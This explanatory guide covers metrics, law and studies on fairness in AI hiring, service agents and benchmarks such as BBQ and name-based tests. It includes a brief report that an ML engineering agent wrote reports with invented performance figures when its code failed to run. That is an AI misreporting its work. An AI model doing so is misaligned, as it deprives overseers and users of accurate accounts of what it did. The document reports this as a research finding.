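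Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered three conditions: calibration within groups, the same average score for qualified people in each group, and the same average score for unqualified people in each group. All three can hold at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the scores predict perfectly.

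The argument is short. Write scores as probabilities from 0 to 1, and let y be the average score of the qualified people in a group and x that of the unqualified. Calibration makes the average score of the whole group equal to its base rate, so p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, which rearranges to

(1 − p) × x = p × (1 − y)

With a base rate of 0.5, x equals 1 − y. With a base rate of 0.3, x equals 3/7 of 1 − y. If x and y are the same in both groups, both equations can hold only when x is 0 and y is 1, which means every qualified person scores 1 and every unqualified person scores 0.

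Yes-or-no decisions can also satisfy equalized odds and predictive parity together without being perfectly accurate. If the agent selected 80% of the qualified people in both groups and none of the unqualified ones, equalized odds would hold, and so would predictive parity, because precision would be 100% in both groups. Demographic parity would still fail if the groups had different shares of qualified people.

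Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that predictions can approximately satisfy their conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. The size of the conflict therefore depends on how much the groups' base rates differ. If 240 people in group B qualified instead of 150, the same agent would have a precision of 88.1% for group B, within one percentage point of its precision for group A, and an impact ratio of 0.97.

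More training cannot remove these conflicts while the base rates differ and the agent makes mistakes. But the base rates depend partly on what the retailer means by "qualified". If the retailer counts only people with two years of shop experience, and the job can be learned in a week, dropping that requirement might bring the groups' base rates much closer together.

### The four-fifths rule

The best-known threshold for an impact ratio comes from US employment law. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under these guidelines, agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The retailer's agent has an impact ratio of 0.69, which is below the threshold of 0.8. It would have to select 180 people from group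 B instead of 155 to reach 0.8.

The error rates depend on who the additional 25 people are. If they all came from the 30 qualified people the agent had rejected, group B's true positive rate would rise to 96.7%, well above group A's. If they were all unqualified, group B's false positive rate would rise from 10% to 17.1%. The retailer would have to change how the agent screens everyone rather than lower the pass mark for one group, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits different cutoffs on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

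The guidelines treat the four-fifths threshold as a rule of thumb. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically significant and large enough to matter in practice. A larger gap may not count if it is based on few people, since chance can push a small group below the threshold. Fairlearn also stresses that a ratio below 0.8 does not establish illegal discrimination, that a ratio above it does not protect an employer from a lawsuit, and that the rule is not valid outside the area of law it came from.

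Using the ratio elsewhere requires caution, partly because it depends on which outcome the tester counts. Suppose a bank's fraud system lets through 98% of payments from one group and 96% from another. The ratio is 0.98, which looks excellent. But the system blocks 2% of payments from the first group and 4% from the second, so payments from the second group are twice as likely to be refused.

### New York City's Local Law 144

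New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to employers that use an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote. They must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias within the year before they use it, publish a summary of the results that includes the impact ratios, and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the sample median. If the retailer interviews only the top 5% of applicants, this measure can miss a large gap in who gets interviewed, because two groups could be equally likely to score above the median while nearly everyone in the top 5% comes from one of them.

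The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.69 and keep using the tool. The law also doesn't require results by age or disability. Because impact ratios don't use correct answers, the published figures don't show whether the tool selects qualified people.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide whether theirs does. An outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that ignored the law or withheld an audit because it disliked the results.

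The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly in response to complaints, and it has received very few. An applicant who never learns that software rejected her is unlikely to complain. The penalty is up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases, according to an audit the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025.

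### Disparate impact in late 2026

Disparate impact is the legal term for a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages one group more than another. The US Supreme Court recognised it in 1971 in Griggs v. Duke Power Co. The company required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well, and both disproportionately excluded Black workers. The court held that a lack of discriminatory intent did not excuse the company.

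The relevant statute is Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Since 1991 it has set out three steps for such a case. First, the people suing must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the people suing can still win by showing that it refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

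The applicants could use the retailer's impact ratio of 0.69 as evidence at the start of a case. The retailer could respond by using the trial shifts to show that the agent is much more likely to select people who can do the job. The applicants might then propose a different screen that is just as good at finding suitable people but rejects fewer people in group B. The law therefore does not require equal selection rates in themselves, but unequal rates can force an employer to justify its methods.

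The federal government has largely stopped bringing these cases. In April 2025 President Trump signed an order against disparate-impact liability. The EEOC then took down its 2023 guidance encouraging employers to check AI tools for adverse impact, as the law firm Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports. The agency also directed its staff to close pending complaints that alleged only disparate impact, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *EEOC Issues Directive To Close All Pending Charges Alleging Only Disparate Impact* (2025).

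The Justice Department went further on 9 June 2026, when its Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional. The office argued that almost every hiring requirement affects some group more than others, so liability for unequal results pushes employers to decide by race. It cited New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better. In the office's view, an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and disparate impact should count only where it points to a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

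The worked example supports part of this argument, since an agent that judged everyone correctly would still have an impact ratio of 0.60. But the statute already gives the employer a defence in that situation. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends the law on these grounds in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, arguing that any screening device should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires. The office's standard would be much easier for an employer to meet. A company could probably defend matching résumés to a job advert as a rational way to save time, without testing whether the matches predict good work.

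The EEOC also plans to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the agency has scheduled the final decision for November 2026 and the effective date for January 2027, though such dates often slip. A separate proposal could affect measurement more, because it would end the duty to keep records that allow analysis by race, sex and ethnicity.

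Title VII has not changed. Workers can still sue, and states can still enforce their own laws. Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from citing their use of AI as a defence against discrimination claims, as Mills reports. National Law Review advises employers to keep analysing their data, but through lawyers so that the results stay confidential. Applicants and researchers may never see the gaps measured by employers who follow this advice.

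### The Workday case

The most important private lawsuit over AI hiring is Mobley v. Workday, in a federal court in California. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's software, which many employers use to sort applicants, discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday was not his prospective employer, so he argues that it was legally the employers' agent, acting on their behalf. In July 2024 the court allowed the claims to proceed (Law and the Workplace, *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*, 2025).

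In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed people aged 40 and over to join a collective age claim against Workday, and more than 15,000 have joined. The EEOC had supported Mobley earlier in the case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). In July 2026 the judge refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

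On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the age collective and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday says that employers make the decisions, that the three disputed features came from two companies, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on. The hearing is on 9 March 2027. The court has not decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

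Much of the dispute is about measurement. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the company handed over do not include it. Without ages, nobody can calculate a selection rate for people over 40. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000 people.

Workday also compares 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature with nearly 500 that had not, and says the plaintiffs describe the same results from both, rejection or silence. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference, because people who join a lawsuit about rejection have mostly been rejected. A better test would compare the selection rates of older and younger applicants at each set of employers, which again requires knowing their ages.

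### Which metric to prefer

People who prefer demographic parity tend to distrust the judgements that other metrics treat as correct answers. If past managers undervalued group B, or if people in group B had fewer chances to gain experience, a metric that relies on those managers' judgements will make the result look fair. Critics reply that requiring equal selection rates ignores real differences in who can do the job.

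Equal opportunity appeals to people who think an applicant's qualifications should determine the outcome. Predictive parity and calibration appeal to those who have to act on the decision, such as a manager reading a shortlist or a judge reading a risk score. The impossibility results show that an agent often cannot satisfy all of these people. Choosing a metric therefore partly means deciding whose mistakes matter most, which a tester cannot settle by calculation.

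Another view is that the aim should be a decent minimum for every group rather than equality between groups. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987) that it matters morally whether people have enough, not whether they have the same. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell apply a similar idea to AI. They propose minimum rates that a system must reach for every group, partly because a developer can close a gap between groups by making the system worse for the group it serves best.

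Suppose one agent selects 60% of the qualified people in both groups, while another selects 90% in group A and 80% in group B. The first agent does better on equal opportunity, which compares the two groups' rates, but only the second meets a minimum rate of 75% in each group. If group B has 150 qualified people, the second agent selects 120 of them and the first selects 90.

This reasoning is convincing when one person's success doesn't reduce anyone else's chances, as when a system detects a disease or decides who is entitled to a benefit. It is less convincing for jobs. If the retailer has only 240 interview slots and draws lots among the qualified people selected, group B gets 90 slots with the 60% agent but only about 83 with the other, because more people from group A are competing for them. When places are limited, a minimum rate should come with a comparison between groups. Someone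 also has to justify the minimum, and a company choosing its own may pick a number its system already reaches.

The following choices seem reasonable starting points:

| Decision | Compare first | Report as well | Correct answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing whom to interview, without good evidence of who can do the job | Selection rates and impact ratios | The same figures within each job | None |
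| Hiring on a test that predicts performance | True positive rates | Selection rates | For selected and rejected applicants |
| Flagging customers for suspected fraud | Share of honest customers flagged | Share of flagged customers who are honest | For flagged and unflagged customers |
| Setting loan terms from a risk score | Calibration within groups | Approval rates among people who would repay | For all applicants, though lenders see repayment only on loans they made |
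| Deciding which patients need urgent care | A minimum true positive rate for every group | The gap between groups | For urgent and non-urgent patients |

An employer in the United States has reason to calculate selection rates in any case, because applicants can still use them in court. The tester should choose the main metric before seeing the results, since the retailer could otherwise report equalized odds and leave out the impact ratio of 0.69. Publishing the four counts for each group lets readers who prefer a different metric calculate it themselves.

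## Metrics for answers, service quality and multi-step runs

A tester can compare selection rates and error rates for the retailer's screening agent because it makes a yes-or-no decision about each applicant. Those metrics are little use for a chatbot that writes a fairytale, or for a returns agent that gives every customer the right refund but needs twice as many messages from some of them. These systems need metrics for the content of their answers, the quality of their service and the steps within a run.

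### Stereotypes in multiple-choice answers

In *BBQ* (2021), Parrish and colleagues introduced the stereotype test that Anthropic uses in its system card. They wrote the questions by hand, drawing on stereotypes documented in the United States about nine attributes, including age, religion and disability. In one question, a grandfather and his grandson try to book a taxi with a phone, and the model has to say who was uncomfortable using the phone.

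The model always chooses between the grandfather, the grandson and some form of "unknown". In the ambiguous version, nothing in the text shows who struggles with the phone, so "unknown" is correct. The disambiguated version adds a sentence that gives the answer. Half the time the answer is the grandfather, which fits the stereotype that old people struggle with phones, and half the time it is the grandson.

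The score for ambiguous questions is

bias score = share of answers that name a person × (2 × share of those answers that follow the stereotype − 1)

Suppose a model answers "unknown" to 950 of 1,000 ambiguous questions, and 40 of the other 50 answers follow the stereotype. The share of answers that name a person is 0.05. The part in brackets is 2 × 0.8 − 1, or 0.6, so the score is 0.03. Scores range from −1, for a model that contradicts the stereotype every time, to 1, for a model that follows it every time. Multiplying by the share of answers that name a person keeps a model from getting a very bad score for one or two mistakes.

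*JBBQ* (2024), a Japanese version of the benchmark, uses a simpler formula. It subtracts the number of answers that contradict the stereotype from the number that follow it, then divides by the number of questions. In this example, the result is (40 − 10)/1,000, again 0.03. The two formulas always agree on ambiguous questions because the number of answers that name a person cancels out.

The two scores can disagree on disambiguated questions. For these, the original score uses only the part in brackets and counts correct and incorrect answers alike, so a model that gets everything right scores zero. The Japanese version takes the model's accuracy when the truth fits the stereotype and subtracts its accuracy when the truth contradicts it. Suppose a model gets 460 of 500 questions right when the truth fits the stereotype and 440 of 500 when it doesn't. The Japanese version gives 0.04. The original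 also gives 0.04 if the model named the wrong person in all 100 errors, but only 0.022 if it answered "unknown" in all of them. Anyone comparing two published scores should check that they come from the same formula.

Language models in 2021 often relied on stereotypes to answer ambiguous questions. Even when the text contained the answer, they were more accurate if that answer fitted a stereotype, by about five percentage points for questions about gender. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 does much better, with bias scores within one percentage point of zero on both kinds of question.

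*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) points out that the bias score formula treats a model as unbiased if it always answers "unknown", but also if its other answers split evenly. A model that named a person at random in every ambiguous question would get all of them wrong and still score about zero. Reports therefore need to give accuracy alongside the bias score, but accuracy can't replace it. *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026) explains that low accuracy on disambiguated questions does not necessarily indicate bias, since the model may just be bad at reading.

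BBQ also leaves out stereotypes from other countries, though the Japanese and Filipino versions partly fill that gap. It uses only multiple-choice questions, so it misses nearly everything else people do with a model. For example, a model could pick "unknown" whenever a test offers it and still make every nurse in its stories a woman. Parrish and colleagues warn that a low score does not prove a model is unbiased.

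### Replies that depend on the user's name

Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tested whether ChatGPT replies differently to users with different names. In their paper, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, they coined the term "first-person fairness" for fairness towards the person using a system, as opposed to the people it ranks. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats, for example because it had stored the name during an earlier conversation.

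The researchers drew on 1.1 million English requests from paying users. They took the first message of a conversation and had the model answer it again as if the user had a different name, chosen from 350 that suggest a gender and a race. They left out later messages because a different reply might have led the user to write something else.

Another language model then compared pairs of replies, one generated for a woman's name and one for a man's. It assessed whether giving one reply to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype and, if so, identified which reply the stereotype would assign to the woman. The researchers hid which name had produced which reply. When they had shown the names earlier, the grading model labeled nearly any difference harmful, often even after they swapped the names.

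Replies also vary at random, so some pairs look stereotyped by chance. One request asked for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose the model picks each meaning half the time whatever the name. In a quarter of pairs, the woman gets education and the man gets engineering, and in another quarter it is the other way round. The metric subtracts these:

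net stereotype rate = share of pairs that fit the stereotype − share of pairs that reverse it

The result here is zero, as it should be. If women got education projects 60% of the time and men 50%, then 30% of pairs (0.6 × 0.5) would fit the stereotype and 20% (0.4 × 0.5) would reverse it. The net rate would be 10%, which equals the difference between the two groups' rates.

Across random English requests, the net rate for gender stereotypes was below 0.1% in all six models, but it varied considerably by task. The oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, averaged more than 2% when users asked for a story, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. Racial stereotypes were generally rarer, with exceptions such as recommending an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name. Accuracy, clarity and other aspects of quality did not differ significantly by gender or race in the grader's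 assessments.

The rates were roughly 3 to 12 times higher before reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards preferred replies. Before this stage, one model interpreted the unexplained request "What is 44:4" as being about adults and infants when the user was called Melissa, and about chromosomes when the user was called Anthony. Afterward, it told both users that 44 divided by 4 is 11. One pair of replies can't establish a pattern, but the drop in rates held across four models and several tasks.

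These results are good evidence that a name alone rarely led ChatGPT to give a stereotyped reply. The evidence is weaker for race, because human raters agreed with the grader less on race than on gender. But the study cannot show that men and women got equally good service, since both replies in each pair answered the same message. If women tend to ask about different things or phrase their requests differently, the comparison leaves out any resulting gap. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge this and cite earlier work in which GPT-4 answered less accurately when a profile described the user as having weaker English or less education. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* adds that the study deals mainly with English text, common US names and two genders.

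OpenAI made the method a routine test of new models. The system card for GPT-5.5 includes a first-person fairness evaluation, and the card for GPT-5.6 describes how it works. The user gives a typically male or female name, such as Brian or Ashley, and then makes a request such as "Write a fairytale". The test uses over 600 requests that produced a lot of bias in an older model, GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-4o grades the replies.

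OpenAI considers these requests about ten times harder than ordinary ones, so it divides the result by ten before publishing. A stereotype rate of 2% on the test would appear as 0.2%. This assumes the same factor applies to every model, which seems doubtful because the requests reflect the weaknesses of one old model. A newer model might have learned to handle fairytales and have unnoticed problems elsewhere. The published metric is also narrower than the 2024 study because it compares only men's and women's names.

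### When groups should get different answers

BBQ and the name test both reward a model for ignoring who someone is. Angelina Wang and colleagues argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) that this is sometimes a mistake. For instance, the US military draft applies to men but not to women, so a model that says it applies equally to both is wrong. Wang and colleagues call the ability to recognise such cases difference awareness.

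The test by Wang and colleagues contains about 16,000 questions. Some concern facts, such as who is subject to the draft. Others depend on values, such as whether calling Muslims terrorists does more harm than calling girls terrorists. They separate the two kinds because a model that gets a fact wrong needs better information, whereas people may reasonably disagree about values.

The test also includes questions where the groups should be treated alike, because otherwise a model could score well by always finding a difference. Suppose 100 questions call for a distinction, and the model makes the right one in 60. It also makes a distinction in 20 questions that don't call for one. Its difference awareness is 60%, and 60 of its 80 distinctions, or 75%, are appropriate. A model that always treated groups alike would have a difference awareness of zero, even if it scored well on BBQ.

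Wang and colleagues tested ten models and found that existing methods of reducing bias can make difference awareness worse. This is plausible because a model trained to avoid generalising about groups may also avoid true statements about them. The value questions are a weaker measure because their correct answers depend on whose judgement the tester adopts.

The returns agent needs to describe the replacement chair to a blind customer rather than send a photograph, and it may need to use shorter sentences with a customer who knows little English. A tester who counted every difference between messages as unfair would penalize the agent for this help. It makes more sense to compare what the customers achieved and how much effort it took them.

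### Measuring an agent's service

Suppose the retailer tests its returns agent on 500 requests from customers who write standard American English and 500 from customers who write in a second language. The requests are equivalent, and the policy allows all of them. The results might look like this:

| Metric | Standard English | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed correctly | 90% | 80% |
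| Valid requests refused | 2% | 5% |
| Conversations passed to an employee | 4% | 9% |
| Customer messages per successful return | 4 | 6 |
| Refund received, as a share of the refund due | 97% | 91% |
| Customers asked for evidence the policy doesn't require | 6% | 18% |

The success gap is the difference between groups in the share of tasks that the agent completes correctly, here 10 percentage points. It is usually the best metric to report first because it reflects the outcome the customer wanted. If the test also contains requests that the policy forbids, the tester should report those separately, because the correct outcome for them is a refusal. Otherwise, with equal numbers of valid and forbidden requests, an agent that granted every request from one group and refused every request from the other would have a success rate of 50% for both.

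Passing a conversation to an employee, known as escalation, can help or hurt the customer. Some customers may prefer it if an employee answers within a minute, but a forty-minute wait is much worse service than customers who stay with the agent get. The tester therefore needs to record how long each customer waited and whether the employee solved the problem, as well as the number of escalations.

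Average message counts can mislead when some conversations fail early. Suppose every standard-English customer has to send an agent 6 messages, whether or not the agent succeeds. Second-language customers have to send 7 messages in the 80% of conversations that succeed, and the agent gives up after 2 in the rest. The average is 6 for both groups, even though every second-language customer who got a refund had to send one more message than a standard-English customer. Reporting the success rate and the average for successful runs together avoids this problem.

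An agent can lose a user money, take up their time or make them type more. In the water bottle example from Yao and colleagues' simulated shop, the customer misses out on $54.04 in savings if the agent exchanges the chair instead of refunding the bottle. Two groups could have equal success rates even though one loses far more money when the agent fails. Comparing the refunds received with the refunds due shows this difference.

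Information-request disparity is the difference between groups in how often the agent asks for extra evidence. In the table it is 12 points. Asking for a photograph of the bottle takes up a customer's time even if she gets her money in the end, and some customers will give up. The comparison should be between customers who supplied the same details at the start, because it is reasonable for the agent to ask for a missing order number.

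### Repeated runs and small failure rates

A customer who shops often needs the agent to work every time. Yao and colleagues' benchmark therefore reports the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task, written pass^k. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, this chance is p multiplied by itself k times:

chance of k successes in a row = pᵏ

With success rates of 90% and 80%, a modest gap becomes a large one:

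| Successes in a row | Standard English | Second language | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% | 10 |
| 2 | 81% | 64% | 17 |
| 4 | 66% | 41% | 25 |
| 6 | 53% | 26% | 27 |
| 20 | 12% | 1% | 11 |

The gap shrinks again for long sequences because the agent almost never completes them for either group. A tester who chose k after seeing the results could therefore make the same agent look much better or worse. The opposite metric is the chance of at least one success in four tries, which is 99.99% for one group and 99.84% for the other, a gap of only 0.15 percentage points. This metric would suit a programmer who can run an agent four times and keep the best result, but not a customer whose refund goes wrong.

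The value of pass^k depends heavily on whether failures are independent across runs. If the agent always succeeds on the same 80% of second-language requests and always fails on the rest, its chance of four successes on a request is still 80%. If its failures on standard English requests are random, its chance of four successes on those is 66%. Second-language customers then appear to get better service, even though their single-run success rate is lower and one in five of them has a request that the agent will never handle. A tester should measure pass^k by repeating each task rather than calculate it from the average, and should publish the single-run success rate with it.

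Small failure rates need attention too. As with the bank's fraud system, success rates of 98% and 96% mean that the second group's failure rate is twice the first's. This matters more as agents improve. If a new model raised the success rates from 90% and 80% to 99% and 98%, the gap would fall from 10 points to 1, but second-language customers would still have twice the failure rate. The percentage points show how much the new model improves service for both groups, and the ratio shows that the remaining failures still fall disproportionately on second-language customers.

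### Finding where a gap arises

If the record of each run shows which steps were right, a tester can locate a gap by calculating the success rate at each stage among the runs that got that far:

| Stage | Standard English | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the right order | 98% | 88% |
| Then chooses the right option | 95% | 94% |
| Then makes the right change | 97% | 97% |
| All three | 90% | 80% |

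Multiplying the three rates gives the overall success rate. Most of the gap in overall success between the two groups arises when the agent looks for the order. If it found the right order equally often for both groups, the gap would fall from 10 points to about 1.

In *DUCX*, Xu, Jin and Li (2026) looked for the source of gaps between patient groups in an agent that answers questions about chest X-rays. A language model directs the agent and decides which tools to call, such as those that classify the image, outline parts of it or draft a report. They tried five language models in this role on two sets of multiple-choice questions, one with 2,500 and one with 2,000, and compared men with women and patients under 60 with older ones.

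The overall gaps in accuracy were mostly between 2 and 4 percentage points. For example, the agent directed by Qwen3 answered 69.1% of the questions in the larger set correctly, with a gap of 2.6 points between age groups and a confidence interval from 0.1 to 6.1. The interval would exclude zero even if the agent treated both groups equally, because Xu and colleagues report the size of the gap without its direction, and random variation almost always makes that size greater than zero. They also report a gap in equalized odds of up to 20.8%, which is hard to interpret because the agent chooses among six answers, none of which is a favourable decision about the patient.

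For each tool, Xu and colleagues compared the agent's accuracy between groups on only the questions where it had used that tool. The gap reached 50% for the tool that outlines parts of the image, but stayed near zero for the classifier. In the other set of questions, the largest gaps came with a tool that displays images. Xu and colleagues do not report how many questions the 50% figure is based on. With only four women and four men, the agent could produce that gap by getting three right in one group and one in the other. The agent also chose when to use the tool, so it may have used it on harder cases in one group.

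The order in which an agent uses tools can also differ between groups. Xu and colleagues calculated how often one tool followed another for each group, then subtracted one group's frequencies from the other's. In one set, the agent was more likely to return to the classifier after displaying the image if the patient was a man. This could reflect unequal treatment, or the men's X-rays may have needed a second look. The comparison cannot separate these explanations because the patients had different X-rays and questions.

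For the final stage, Xu and colleagues compared the agent's written reasoning. Another language model graded its quality, and the researchers counted references to age or gender and cautious words such as "possibly". With Qwen3-VL, the average number of cautious words per answer in one set differed by about 5.3 between men and women, but the confidence interval ran from almost 0 to 14. With Gemini 3 Flash, the difference was about 0.01. Cautious wording matters because a doctor might give less weight to a hesitant answer, even a correct one.

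The study's method is more convincing than its evidence that these agents are unfair. A retailer could improve on the study by giving its agent the same order details and policy text for both groups of customers. This would help show whether the gap comes from how the agent finds that information or how it uses it.

### Decisions that several agents make together

Some systems divide a decision among several agents, which discuss a case or vote on it. Testing each agent separately may not reveal how the whole system treats people. Suppose three agents assess loan applications independently, and each approves 70% of the creditworthy applicants in group A and 60% in group B. If the majority decides, the system approves 78% of those in group A and 65% of those in group B, so the gap grows from 10 percentage points to nearly 14. But if each agent approves 90% and 80%, the majority approves 97%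 and 90%, and the gap shrinks to less than 8.

Agents that talk to each other are harder to predict. *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (Madigan and colleagues, 2025) simulated financial decisions such as credit scoring and income estimation, varying how the agents communicated and reached a decision. Madigan and colleagues found patterns of bias that they could not trace to any individual agent, and they recommend testing the system as a whole. Yang-Smith and colleagues describe a study by Borah and Mihalcea in which implicit gender bias tended to increase after agents interacted.

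Simulations cannot show how often this happens at real lenders, whose systems also include credit rules and human staff. But they are enough to show that a bank that has tested each of its agents for fairness still has to test the final decisions. It should repeat that test if it changes how the agents vote or what they can read of each other's reasoning.

### Prediction models that agents build

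An agent can also affect people through the software it produces. Machine learning engineering agents take a dataset and a request in ordinary language, then write and train a prediction model. That model may make thousands of predictions about other people, so the success gap between the people making requests is only part of the problem.

Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026), in *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, asked two such agents, AIDE and MLZero, to build models that detect skin cancer in photographs. The agents had more than 17,000 images labelled by skin tone to learn from. The researchers then tested the models on 656 other images, balanced between light and dark skin.

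The quality metric was AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen malignant case a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The fairness metric was the gap between the model's highest and lowest AUC across skin tones. Both the AUC and the gap matter, because a model that guessed at random for everyone would have no gap.

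The researchers wrote four versions of the request. One didn't mention fairness, one added "Be fair towards skin tone", one specified the gap to minimise, and the most detailed also suggested techniques for reducing it. Each agent worked on each version seven times, making 28 runs per agent.

A general request for fairness had no visible effect on how AIDE worked. None of the seven programs it wrote after that request read the skin tone labels. When the request specified the gap, three of seven programs checked it and tried to reduce it, and when the request also suggested techniques, all seven did. The gap did not improve. AIDE often gave more weight to images of the less common skin tones, but its models did little better than chance on the darkest skin.

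All the models the agents wrote scored at least 10 points below a panel of dermatologists on AUC, and they were less fair than the best model written by human experts. Results varied widely between runs, so a single run would have been an unreliable measure of either agent. One likely reason for the lack of progress is that the agents choose among their attempts by overall predictive performance, so a fairer attempt has no advantage unless it also scores better on average. Richter and colleagues call the results preliminary. They tested one medical task with OpenAI models from 2025, and agents based on newer models may do better.

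The experiment shows why a tester should not count fairness checks in the agent's code as a measure of fairness. All seven of AIDE's programs for the most detailed request contained such checks, but the finished models were no fairer. The agent's own report can be even less reliable. In some early runs, a software fault prevented AIDE's programs from running, but AIDE still wrote reports with invented performance figures. The researchers found the real gap only by testing the finished models on separate images with known skin tones.

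## Building matched test cases that differ only in a group signal

Xu and colleagues could not tell whether their X-ray agent treated men and women differently, because the men and women in the test had different X-rays. A matched set avoids this problem because its test cases are identical except for a signal of group membership, such as a name. If the retailer's screening agent invites Emily Walker to an interview and rejects Lakisha Walker, who has the same work history, the reason must be the name or the agent's random variation.

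Economists have long used this method to test employers. In a correspondence audit, researchers apply for real jobs on behalf of invented people and count the replies. Bertrand and Mullainathan made the design famous in 2004 with an experiment in Boston and Chicago, where employers favoured applicants with names typical of white Americans. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters (2022) ran a larger test, sending about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, put that study's gap in reply rates at 2.1 percentage points, while Gao and colleagues put it at 1.6 points after adjustment for employer and occupation.

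An employer would probably notice the same résumé arriving under two names, so researchers have to vary the résumés and compare average responses for each group. They can give both versions of the same résumé to a language model that keeps no memory between requests, though the model may still recognise a single version as part of a test.

Anthropic published an early adaptation for language models, DiscrimEval, in 2023. It covers 70 kinds of decision, such as whether to approve a loan. Each decision has a template with blanks for age, gender and race, and filling in every combination produces 9,450 prompts. When not instructed to avoid discrimination, Claude 2.0 tended to favour women and non-white people and to disfavour people over 60.

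### How to build a matched set

Suppose the retailer wants to know whether its screening agent treats applicants differently by sex or race. The tester starts with 200 applications and removes everything that hints at either, including names, titles, pronouns and memberships of women's or ethnic associations. If the test also covers age, the tester removes graduation years too. Keita and colleagues started with 2,484 public résumés that were already anonymous, but still deleted the word "exotic" or "primitive" from six of them because a model might treat it as a description of ethnicity.

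The tester then chooses a signal to put back:

| Signal | Example | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Emily or Lakisha | Appears on nearly every real application | Suggests class and age as well as race |
| Stated attribute | "The applicant is a 62-year-old woman" | Leaves no doubt about the group | Rare in real applications |
| Pronoun or title | she/her, Mr | Clear about gender | Tells the model nothing about race |
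| Affiliation | A society for Black engineers | Realistic for some applicants | May count as relevant experience |

Next, the tester crosses the attributes, so that each sex appears with each race. If every woman in a test were white and every man Black, the tester couldn't separate the effect of sex from that of race. Crossing can also reveal a penalty that falls only on an intersectional group, such as Black women. Keita and colleagues combined two genders with six ethnic groups, which made twelve versions of every résumé and 29,808 applications in all.

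Before the test is run, a simple program can check that the versions differ only where they should by deleting the inserted signals and comparing the remaining text word for word. The tester should also ask the model which group each version suggests. When Keita and colleagues did this, four models recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time. They recognised the Native American versions only 48% of the time and the white ones 8%, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. If a model treats the Native American versions like the others, it may have missed the signal.

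Each version then goes to the agent as a separate request, with the same instructions and settings. An agent that saw both versions at once would have to choose between two otherwise identical applicants, which is a different task from judging one.

Finally, the tester subtracts one version's result from the other's within each matched set and averages the differences. An excellent résumé and a poor one may score 40 points apart, but that doesn't affect the difference between Emily's score and Lakisha's on the same résumé. A matched test can therefore detect a small gap with far fewer cases than a comparison of unrelated applicants.

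### Flip rates and score differences

The counterfactual flip rate is the share of matched pairs in which changing only the group signal changes the decision:

counterfactual flip rate = pairs with different decisions / all matched pairs

For scores, the equivalent is the mean absolute score difference. The tester takes the difference between the two scores in each pair, ignores its sign, and averages over all pairs. If a matched set has more than two versions, every possible pair counts, so a set covering six ethnic groups has 15 pairs.

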